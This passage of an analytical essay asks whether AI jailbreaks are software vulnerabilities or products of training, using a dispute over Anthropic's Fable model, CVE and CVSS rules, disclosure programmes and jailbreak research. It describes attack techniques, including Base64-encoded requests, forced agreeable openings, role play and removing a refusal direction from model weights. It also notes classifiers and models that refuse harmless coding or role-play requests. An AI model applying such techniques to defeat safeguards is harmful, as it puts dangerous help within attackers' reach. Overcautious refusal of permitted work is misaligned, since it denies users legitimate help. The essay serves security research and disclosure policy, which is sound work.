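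The company may not have meant to change its definition, since its June post goes on to mention users who prompt a model "in unusual ways to trick the classifiers". But the two short descriptions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the Amazon test was a jailbreak.

Anthropic has also used a third standard. Responding to a different claim about Fable, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity, such as developing biological weapons. This standard is close to the definition by capability gain, and it would exclude the minor jailbreaks that the company described in June.

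How unusual a prompt is makes a poor test of whether it is a jailbreak. If asking Fable to fix code had exposed flaws that only Mythos could find, the ordinary wording would have made the problem worse, because anyone could have discovered the prompt by accident and Anthropic couldn't have blocked it without disrupting many programmers. What counts as unusual also changes. Role-play prompts were a novelty when ChatGPT came out, but within a year people had shared hundreds of them.

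The word does keep an innocent programmer from being labelled a jailbreaker for asking a model to fix some code. A test of whether the user meant to get around a safeguard would do this more directly, and would still cover an attacker who used ordinary language.

### The case under the three definitions

If a jailbreak means getting something the developer intended to withhold, the patches don't qualify. Fable's filter blocked the request for a review, but Anthropic's later list indicates that the company did not intend to withhold repairs of known flaws from anyone. The exploit demonstration might qualify, depending on whether it counts as exploit development or as part of testing a repair. This conclusion relies on a list that Anthropic published after the dispute, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

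Calling "fix this code" a jailbreak is easier to justify under the definition that compares a plain request with an altered one. Fable refused to reveal the vulnerabilities when the researchers asked it to review the code's security, but revealed them through its patches when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers were also trying to get past the safeguards, since they were testing them.

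One objection to calling this a jailbreak is that a repair and a security review are different tasks, and Fable never wrote the review it had refused to write. The objection is fair if the forbidden behaviour is listing vulnerabilities, but weaker if it is revealing where they are. The public accounts don't report how many times the researchers tried each wording, so nobody can use them to estimate how much the change in wording raised the chance of an answer.

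Under the third definition, the flaws Amazon used don't show that the technique is a jailbreak, because an attacker could have found them with other models. The technique would count as a jailbreak if it also worked on flaws those models miss.

### Which disagreements were about the word

The government and Anthropic both called the technique a jailbreak, though Anthropic at first added "potential". They disagreed about what it could do. Herrera and Nolan report that officials maintained it unlocked dangerous abilities even after Anthropic had explained that other models could do the same. An experiment could largely settle this factual disagreement. Testers could take real programs with flaws that Mythos has found and weaker models have missed, ask Fable, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix the code without telling them where to look, and compare the repairs.

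Anthropic's published comparison covered only the flaws in the Amazon report, and the company gave no figures on whether "fix this code" worked on harder flaws. It says that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic and Moussouris both thought that the technique produced routine defensive work available from other models, but Anthropic classed it as a minor jailbreak and Moussouris said it wasn't a bypass at all. More testing wouldn't resolve this, because they agreed about what the model had done. They disagreed about whether a user bypasses a safeguard by getting anything the filter blocks, or only by getting something the filter exists to prevent.

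Anthropic and Sacks also disagreed about how to respond. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed or the model withdrawn. Two people could agree on the facts and on the word "jailbreak" and still disagree about the response, because it depends on how much risk they will accept during an investigation. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could ever bypass. Withdrawing Fable for a few days to test it on harder flaws would have been easier to defend.

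### The new classifier

Moussouris predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

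Anthropic could block the technique, but Moussouris was right that doing so would have a drawback. The company acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she replied that this routine work is what defenders do every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos.

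Anthropic's post doesn't quantify the increase in false alarms, which makes the 99% figure hard to judge. A filter that blocked every request involving code would score 100%. The figure also applies to only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other ways of asking for the same help.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had already found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable and reproduce the exploit demonstration. For the flaws in the Amazon report, blocking Fable therefore does little to stop an attacker unless Opus 4.8 also refuses. The new classifier improves security mainly when Fable would find something that Opus 4.8 would miss, and Anthropic's published comparison didn't include any such flaws.

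## The case for treating jailbreaks as software vulnerabilities

The people arguing over "fix this code" borrowed much of their vocabulary from software security. Amazon's researchers reported a flaw, and Anthropic released a fix. Ordinary software has agreed rules for deciding what counts as a vulnerability, how serious it is and whom to tell. If jailbreaks are software vulnerabilities, the same rules should apply to them.

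### The official criteria

Publicly known software flaws usually get an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, so that everyone dealing with a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. The programme authorises companies and other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to assign these identifiers.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality means keeping information from people who shouldn't have it, integrity means preventing unauthorised changes, and availability means keeping the system running. A broader clause also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone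 to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, its security procedures, internal controls or implementation that a threat source, such as an attacker, could exploit or trigger. Together, the definitions raise four questions about a jailbreak: whether there is a security policy, whether the product has a weakness, whether someone can exploit it, and whether anyone suffers a loss.

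Anyone with an account can exploit a weakness in the model by typing a prompt. This is still an exploit even though the attacker is also the customer, just as it would be if a bank's customer found a way to read other people's statements.

There is also a weakness, at least in NIST's sense. Refusal training and classifiers are controls inside the product, and they sometimes fail.

Whether a developer's rule counts as a security policy depends on what it forbids. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to write ransomware clearly counts, because it exists to keep hacking ability away from attackers. OpenAI's old ban on political lobbying emails had nothing to do with security. So a jailbreak could meet this criterion for one request but not for another on the same model.

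### Whose security does a jailbreak breach?

The question about loss is the hardest to answer, because when a chatbot tells a user how to make a bomb, nobody has read private data, altered a record or crashed a server.

In *Jailbreaking*, a post for the security company Blue41, Van hamme wrote that companies do not care about jailbreaks. He partly agreed, because a jailbroken model offered little that search engines and textbooks didn't, and criminals could more easily download an open model with its refusals already removed. But he expected this to change as models became more capable and people let them handle email and payments.

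Anthropic now restricts Fable because people could use its hacking abilities to do harm. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

Greater danger is a good reason to take jailbreaks seriously, but it doesn't by itself make them security breaches. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital loses confidential data through a flaw in its own software, which the model only helped the criminal find or use.

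The CVE Program's definition offers a way round this difficulty because it lists "another violation of security policy" as a possible security impact, alongside an attacker gaining access and a system becoming less available. It also allows that social and technical change can create new kinds of vulnerability, as when faster computers made old forms of encryption insecure. A refusal that only prevented embarrassment in 2022 may protect something important today. On this reading, a jailbreak can reveal a vulnerability if it gets a chatbot to help with hacking, but not if it only gets the chatbot to swear.

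The definition of a vulnerability applies without modification when the model can take actions. If a jailbroken assistant discloses or changes customer records, the business has lost confidentiality or integrity in the ordinary sense.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a different objection, about where the flaw is. The company compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the flaw is in the website that passed them on. NVIDIA argues that a model given a jailbreak prompt is likewise applying its training, and that the failure belongs to the application that didn't detect or limit the prompt.

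NVIDIA's reasoning still allows for a vulnerability in the application around the model. ChatGPT and Claude are such applications, with filters and account controls. If either fails to block a request it should have blocked, that could be a flaw in the application. NVIDIA also describes the CVE definition as covering only confidentiality, integrity and availability, omitting the clause that best supports treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities.

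### A filter that sometimes misses

A bigger obstacle in the CVE rules is the CVE Program's advice against treating the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. For example, nobody assigns a CVE identifier when one advertisement gets through a spam filter. Safety classifiers are also imperfect detectors, so most techniques that get past them wouldn't qualify.

One of the programme's two examples of exceptions is a specific vulnerability in the detector's implementation. If a classifier checked only the first 10,000 words of a request, for instance, a user could hide a forbidden question after them. That would be an ordinary programming fault, unlike a rewording that the classifier misjudges.

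The other exception is for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective". That might describe the safeguards on Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI's testers defeated so easily. It would be much harder to make that case for Fable's safeguards.

It is less clear whether refusal training counts as detection at all, since the model both judges the request and writes the answer. In doubtful cases, the programme tells its numbering authorities to lean towards assigning an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. It also forbids them to base the decision solely on a product's use of AI. If the supplier says its product has a vulnerability, the authorities should normally agree. The developer's opinion therefore matters a lot, as it does under the first definition of a jailbreak.

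### Separating the weakness from the prompt

People who call jailbreaks vulnerabilities often use "jailbreak" to mean both a flaw and the exploit that takes advantage of it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers handle newly found flaws, published a notice titled *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (Cullen, 2025). The notice calls the problem a "jailbreak vulnerability", but it also includes a statement from a developer that wants its models to be "more robust against exploits, including jailbreaks".

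It is clearer to call the model's failure to refuse the vulnerability, and the prompt that takes advantage of it the exploit. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article from July 2026, takes a similar view, likening jailbreaks to "vulnerability exploitation". Strictly speaking, then, a jailbreak is evidence of a vulnerability rather than the vulnerability itself.

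The distinction helps classify cases where a model answers a plain request. Nobody has jailbroken the model under the second definition, but it still has a weakness, which is worse because it needs no exploit. Retraining an open model is the reverse case. MITRE counts it as a jailbreak, but it isn't a vulnerability, because the user has deliberately changed their own copy. The CVE Program similarly advises against treating well-documented changes by an authorised user as vulnerabilities.

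The distinction also helps in judging a fix, because a developer that blocks a particular prompt has stopped one exploit but may not have removed the weakness behind it. This seems to have happened with the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested, since most of the blocked ones worked again after rewording. Their result doesn't settle whether a developer can remove the weakness itself.

Jailbreaks are harder to count than ordinary software vulnerabilities. The CVE programme gives flaws separate identifiers if they can be fixed independently of each other, and a single identifier if the authority assigning them isn't sure. For ordinary software, an engineer can usually compare the faulty lines of code. But a model's tendency to comply is spread across billions of weights, so it may be impossible to tell whether a hundred successful prompts exploit one weakness or dozens.

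Conversely, one prompt that works on several companies' products may count as several vulnerabilities. Under the CVE rules, products that don't share the vulnerable code should get separate identifiers, even if the same exploit works on all of them. CERT/CC covered such a case in a single notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). This was convenient for readers, but the "two" in the title is the number of jailbreaks rather than the number of weaknesses in the products.

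On 1 October 2025, a working group presented the CVE programme's governing board with draft guidance on when flaws in AI products should get identifiers. According to the minutes (CVE Board, 2025), the board discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities "from weaknesses or exploits".

### Scoring a jailbreak as a software flaw

Security teams commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 3.1, which is still widely used, has eight basic inputs. The table shows how they apply to a jailbreak that gets forbidden text from an online chatbot that has no access to other systems.

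| Input | What it measures | Value for the jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Clear: the attack works over the internet |
| Privileges required | Access the attacker needs beforehand | Clear: at most an ordinary account |
| User interaction | Whether a victim has to do something | Clear: no |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Unclear if the prompt works only sometimes |
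| Scope | Whether the harm reaches beyond the flawed component | Unclear if the harm is to people, not computers |
| Confidentiality | Information exposed | Unclear unless the answer contains private data |
| Integrity | Unauthorised changes | Unclear: the answer breaks a rule, but no stored data changes |
| Availability | Loss of service | Clear: none |

Each input has a fixed number. For confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*), the numbers are 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If the harm stays within the flawed component, the score is

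6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 × *V* × *K* × *P* × *U*,

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. Here *V* is attack vector, *K* complexity, *P* privileges and *U* user interaction. If there is no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the score is zero, however easy the attack is.

Suppose an ordinary flaw lets anyone on the internet read a company's customer database. The confidentiality loss is high, so the first part of the formula is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The attack needs no special conditions, no account and no action by another user, so the second part is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The total, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5.

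For a reliable jailbreak by someone with an account, the second part is about 2.84. The final score is then 0 if the assessor decides that the forbidden answer isn't a loss of integrity, 4.3 if it is a low loss, and 6.5 if it is a high one. The complexity rating is also uncertain. A prompt that works once in 50 tries depends on chance, which suggests high complexity, but retrying takes little effort, which suggests low complexity. With a low integrity loss, rating the complexity high instead of low reduces the score from 4.3 to 3.1.

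None of the inputs measures how dangerous the answer is to other people. A limerick and a weapon design would get the same score if both broke the developer's rules in the same way. The separate severity scales for jailbreaks account for this danger by scoring capability gain.

CVSS handles jailbreaks badly, but it also has trouble with ordinary software flaws, so the poor fit doesn't show that jailbreaks aren't vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system, and that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, a government inspector found that NIST's severity scores matched those of independent assessors only 12%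 of the time.

### What the label could bring

The practical argument for calling jailbreaks vulnerabilities is that security researchers already have a working system for reporting vulnerabilities. A researcher tells the company privately and agrees to keep quiet for a limited period, typically a few months, while the company fixes the flaw. The researcher can then publish the findings and take credit. If several companies are affected, CERT/CC, which has done this work since 1988, can coordinate between them.

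Rich Barton-Cooper, a jailbreak researcher, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue in AI Frontiers that people who find jailbreaks have no reporting system comparable to the one for software vulnerabilities. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear steps for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, which provide no way to describe the technique.

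A single company can treat jailbreaks differently from ordinary flaws. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of technical vulnerabilities within three business days, and promises to agree on a timetable for publication once it has a fix. Its policy excludes jailbreaks, which the company encourages people to report through "dedicated channels" instead.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But participants must be accepted into the programs and sign non-disclosure agreements that cover even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. The agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same vulnerability. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that participants can't see.

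The label matters most directly for legal protection. Many companies promise not to take action against people who test their products in good faith and follow the rules of a disclosure programme. Searching for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's usage policy, and the promise may not cover researchers who do so if the programme excludes jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and share jailbreak data with each other. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited period for repairs. Researchers would then get a bounty and public credit, and the clearinghouse would publish statistics on how quickly developers fixed each model's problems.

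*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) similarly calls for standard reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to pass each report to everyone it affects. It refers to "flaws" in AI systems, a term that covers more than security vulnerabilities.

Their wording suggests that developers could provide most of these benefits without deciding whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Anthropic already does this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, but it shows that a company can set up a reporting channel simply by choosing to.

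Developers also have reason to resist calling jailbreaks vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a record of known risks could help people who later sue for negligence, so a company has an incentive to leave reports unanswered. A formal vulnerability report would presumably be stronger evidence than an email about a chatbot's bad behaviour.

The number of reports could be a problem too. In May 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*, open-source maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious software flaws that Anthropic had formally reported through Project Glasswing, and some had asked the company to slow down. Automated searches can also produce many jailbreaks. A reporting channel that treated each prompt as a new vulnerability would soon be overwhelmed. Whoever ran it would have to group reports by weakness, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

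### How institutions have classified jailbreaks

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in April 2023, excluded jailbreaks because, the company said, model safety problems were not separate bugs it could fix directly. Google also left jailbreaks out of the AI bounty programme it launched in October 2025. According to AI Frontiers, Google believes that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who report that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks, dispute Google's view because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

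CERT/CC treated jailbreaks as vulnerabilities in two notices in January and April 2025. By November 2025, OpenAI was calling them "AI model safety vulnerabilities", but it kept them separate from the "technical security vulnerabilities" for which it assigns CVE identifiers.

That exclusion makes less practical difference than it seems. OpenAI generally doesn't assign identifiers to flaws on its own servers either, only to flaws in software it distributes. An identifier is most useful when customers have to install an update, and ChatGPT's users have nothing to install when OpenAI changes a classifier on its servers.

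The bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks are the clearest change since 2023, but they cover only the most dangerous cases. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have accepted that some jailbreaks deserve the same treatment as serious security flaws, but not that jailbreaks in general are security flaws.

The US government has created a vulnerability clearinghouse, but it apparently doesn't cover jailbreaks. President Trump ordered it in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs officials to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities", confirm them and help distribute patches. It doesn't mention jailbreaks or define a software vulnerability.

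The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, is meant to deal with flaws that AI finds in other software. An official said it would keep companies and agencies from wasting effort looking for the same flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle screens reports and passes qualifying ones to VINCE, the platform CISA uses to coordinate disclosure.

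A jailbreak report could still reach that platform by another route. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. But that process was built for conventional products, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has fields for the product's name and version number. A person using a chatbot may not know which version of the model and its filters produced an answer, and the developer can change either without notice.

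### Does jailbreaking break the law?

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime in many circumstances to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot normally has permission to use it, so the question is whether getting past a refusal exceeds that permission. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violating the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Kumar, 2024) finds that the law is unclear on this.

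Much depends on the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a licence plate in a database for money. The court described access as a gate that is either up or down, and held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper.

A jailbreaker could argue that the gate to the chatbot was up, and that asking forbidden questions only broke the terms of use. A prosecutor could reply that the model's refusal meant the gate was down. The prosecutor's argument is weaker if the model usually refuses a question but occasionally answers it, because the gate is then not clearly up or down. The argument is stronger if the prompt gets the application to reveal another customer's files, because the user never had access to those files.

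Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases under this law against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. That doesn't settle the matter, because the order concerns attacks made with AI, not attempts to trick it.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act once made phone jailbreaking legally doubtful. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption to the Act for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It found that the obstacles researchers described, such as losing their accounts, came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the Act. The decision didn't establish that jailbreaking a model is illegal, but it left researchers without explicit protection.

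An existing exemption covers good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", so calling a jailbreak a vulnerability could help a researcher rely on it. The Copyright Office is now reviewing the exemptions for 2027 to 2030, and *Policy Pulse* reported that petitions were due by 24 August 2026. Even a broader exemption wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Researchers would need the company to promise not to do that, perhaps using the template terms for good-faith AI research published by the bug-bounty company HackerOne.

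## The case that jailbreaks are not bugs but results of how models are trained

An engineer fixes an ordinary software bug by finding where the code departs from what its programmers intended. If a program crashes on long names, the fault may be one line that lacks a length check. A jailbroken model has no such line, because the code that runs the model works correctly and does the same calculation whether the model refuses or complies. The outcome depends on the weights, which come from training.

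On this view, a jailbroken model has only done what its training made likely, so the jailbreak isn't a bug. The argument matters mainly because people expect a company to fix its bugs. If nothing is broken in the usual sense, it is unclear what fixing a jailbreak would mean.

### Two causes in the training

The best-known explanation comes from *Jailbroken*, in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested the leading models of spring 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They proposed that jailbreaks have two causes. In the first, competing objectives, developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. In the second, mismatched generalisation, pre-training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can understand a request in a form that it never learned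 to refuse.

To test the first cause, researchers told the model to begin its answer with a phrase of cheerful agreement. This instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises a model for refusing such instructions. A refusal is also unlikely to follow the phrase, because people rarely agree to something and then refuse in the next sentence. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests under this attack, but only 6% when the phrase was a neutral "Hello!". The difference is about five answers, so the experiment is suggestive at best, and Claude v1.3 resisted both versions completely.

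The conflict is also visible in what the training rewards. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI based GPT-4's training on an earlier method that, roughly, maximises

reward − *β* · (drift from the original model) + *γ* · (skill at predicting ordinary text),

where the reward reflects the answers people prefer, and *β* and *γ* set how much the other two terms count. A change that makes refusals more reliable can lose points on those terms. A bigger model trained on more data would still face the same formula, so they argue that scale alone won't remove the conflict. The formula shows that the goals can conflict, though not how often they do. A model that refused every harmful request and helped with everything else could still score well on all three terms.

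For the second cause, Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read it in pre-training, and it answered 34% of the encoded requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't decode them. GPT-4's greater ability had made it more vulnerable to this attack. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't detect a forbidden request written in it.

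Combining several attacks worked much better than using one. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude, and at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded on every request for each model. But the researchers couldn't inspect either company's training data, so their evidence for the causes was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for these failures as not well enough understood.

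### What later studies confirmed and revised

Anthropic has since closed most of the gaps that disguises such as Base64 exploited. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Anthropic's models using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Fixed disguises, including Base64, ciphers and DAN-style role play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Attacks in which another model kept rewriting the prompt after seeing the response succeeded much more often, and the strongest worked on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

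So developers can extend safeguards to forms of input they once missed, but they may still miss combinations of those forms. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for the second cause from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of gap by rewriting harmful tasks in styles from the humanities while keeping their aim.

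The claim that scaling up models won't fix jailbreaks has held up fairly well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on capability tests with their resistance to jailbreaks. The scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097).

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance", meaning that rewording a harmful request changes the model's response even though the aim is the same. The paper uses 100 harmful requests and their jailbroken versions to train the model to give a disguised request the same refusal as the plain one. If this works, better training could fix part of the problem that Wei and colleagues called inherent in current training. But the test used 100 other requests in the same format,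 so passing it wouldn't show that the model also resists new kinds of disguise.

### Where refusal sits inside a model

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that current safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. This would explain why a cheerful opening phrase is so effective.

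Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens 99% of its responses to a forbidden question with a refusal and the other 1% with agreement. After opening with agreement, it answers the question 90% of the time. A plain request therefore gets an answer 0.9% of the time (0.01 × 0.9). A prompt that always makes the model open with agreement raises this to 90%, without changing how the model behaves after the opening.

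The same paper examines the machine-generated strings that attackers add to requests. It finds that the most effective strings dominate the model's computation just before the answer begins, with about 1.5 times the influence of similarly built prompts.

Refusal may also be localised to one or more directions in a model's internal state. That state is a long list of numbers at each token, and a direction is a particular pattern in the list. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 paper whose title states that a single direction mediates refusal, and a later one that describes "concept cones", which are ranges of directions. If *h* is the internal state and *r* is a refusal direction of length 1, subtracting (*h* · *r*)*r* from *h* removes that pattern and leaves the rest unchanged. Someone with a model's weights can use such edits to stop it refusing.

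This weakens the claim that no specific fault can be identified, because researchers can sometimes say roughly where refusal happens and why it fails. But they still can't fix the failure the way a programmer would add a missing length check. Removing the direction stops the model from refusing, and strengthening it would presumably make the model refuse harmless requests too. Neither edit helps the model recognise harmful requests that it currently misses.

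### "Not bugs, they are features"

The argument has an older counterpart in research on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. An adversarial example is a picture changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers make these mistakes because they rely on patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change to the picture can reverse. Many researchers had previously regarded the mistakes as quirks of the classifier or its limited training data.

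In their framework, a feature *f* assigns a number to each picture *x*, and the correct label *y* is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero on average. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst small change, *δ*, to every picture:

E[min<sub>*δ*</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0.

The shape of an animal's ears might pass both tests, while a faint texture spread across the picture passes only the first. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for being right, so it doesn't favor the ears over the texture.

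To show that such fragile features are real, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered small pictures from ten categories until a classifier put each one in a different category. They then relabelled each picture with that new category, so the whole collection looked wrongly labelled to a person. A new classifier trained only on this collection labelled 63.3% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. The invisible changes must therefore have carried information about the categories.

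Faint traces of robust features may explain part of this result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that they could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a version of the experiment with randomly chosen labels. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which every picture from one category got the same wrong label, so any visible features the classifier learned would have misled it on normal pictures. It still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

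Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from faults in one classifier, not from the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. Some jailbreaks may be similar. According to the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), models with the same training can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. That difference would have to come from chance in training, such as its random starting values, rather than from the method or the data.

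Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say researchers still don't agree on why adversarial pictures work. They suggest that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. If 100 unrelated features each shift a target feature by 0.01, an attacker who nudges all of them at once shifts it by 1. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of overlap changed how easily attacks succeeded, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. Their account would also explain why the relabelled pictures were informative.

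### Does the parallel carry over to refusals?

Jailbreaks only partly resemble the adversarial pictures that fool image classifiers. *Jailbroken* points out that an adversarial picture makes a classifier wrong, whereas a jailbreak is meant to draw out an ability the model really has, so the jailbroken answer may be accurate. Jailbreaks also tend to be readable, and one wording can work for many requests. Machine-generated strings are the closest match, and *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) reports that features taken from harmless data can work as such attacks. A role-play prompt is less like an adversarial picture, since anyone can see its purpose.

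The comparison works better for the decision to refuse, which is a kind of classification. Suppose nearly all the harmful requests in a model's refusal training are direct questions in plain English. Direct wording is then a useful sign of a request to refuse, but a fragile one, because an attacker can ask for the same thing without it. This describes mismatched generalisation in the terms Ilyas and colleagues use, as reliance on a useful but fragile feature. Competing objectives have no obvious counterpart in an image classifier, which is trained only to choose the right label.

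Although image classifiers' vulnerability to attack was not a bug, it could be reduced by changing the training data instead of the code. Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt a training set so that it contained mainly the features that an attack-resistant classifier used. Ordinary training on that set produced a classifier that was much harder to fool.

### Patching a fault and lowering a probability

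An engineer can verify the repair for the missing length check by reading the program. If every name passes through the new check before it reaches the code that crashes, the repair also works for names that nobody has tested.

Nobody can read a model's weights in this way, so a developer has to test a sample of attacks. Suppose *n* independent attempts all fail. The true success rate *p* could still be as high as the value at which

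(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05,

which is approximately 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. After 3,000 failed attempts, the developer can rule out a success rate above about 0.1%. Even that applies only to attempts like the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones. The 99% figure for the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report has the same limit.

Retraining can still block a whole class of attacks rather than a single prompt. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including one that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4. The training also went too far, since Claude refused even a harmless question placed inside one of those role plays. Claude also remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

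Newer models can also lose earlier improvements. The two kinds of attack that Franco ran against all three models succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. One attempt at rewording a request persuasively worked on 0.42% of requests with Fable 5 and 7.63% with Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the rise.

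New versions of ordinary software reintroduce old bugs too. Engineers guard against this by keeping a test for each bug they fix and running it on every release. Developers should do the same with known jailbreaks, but passing these tests shows only that those prompts failed that time.

### Two attempts to count what still works

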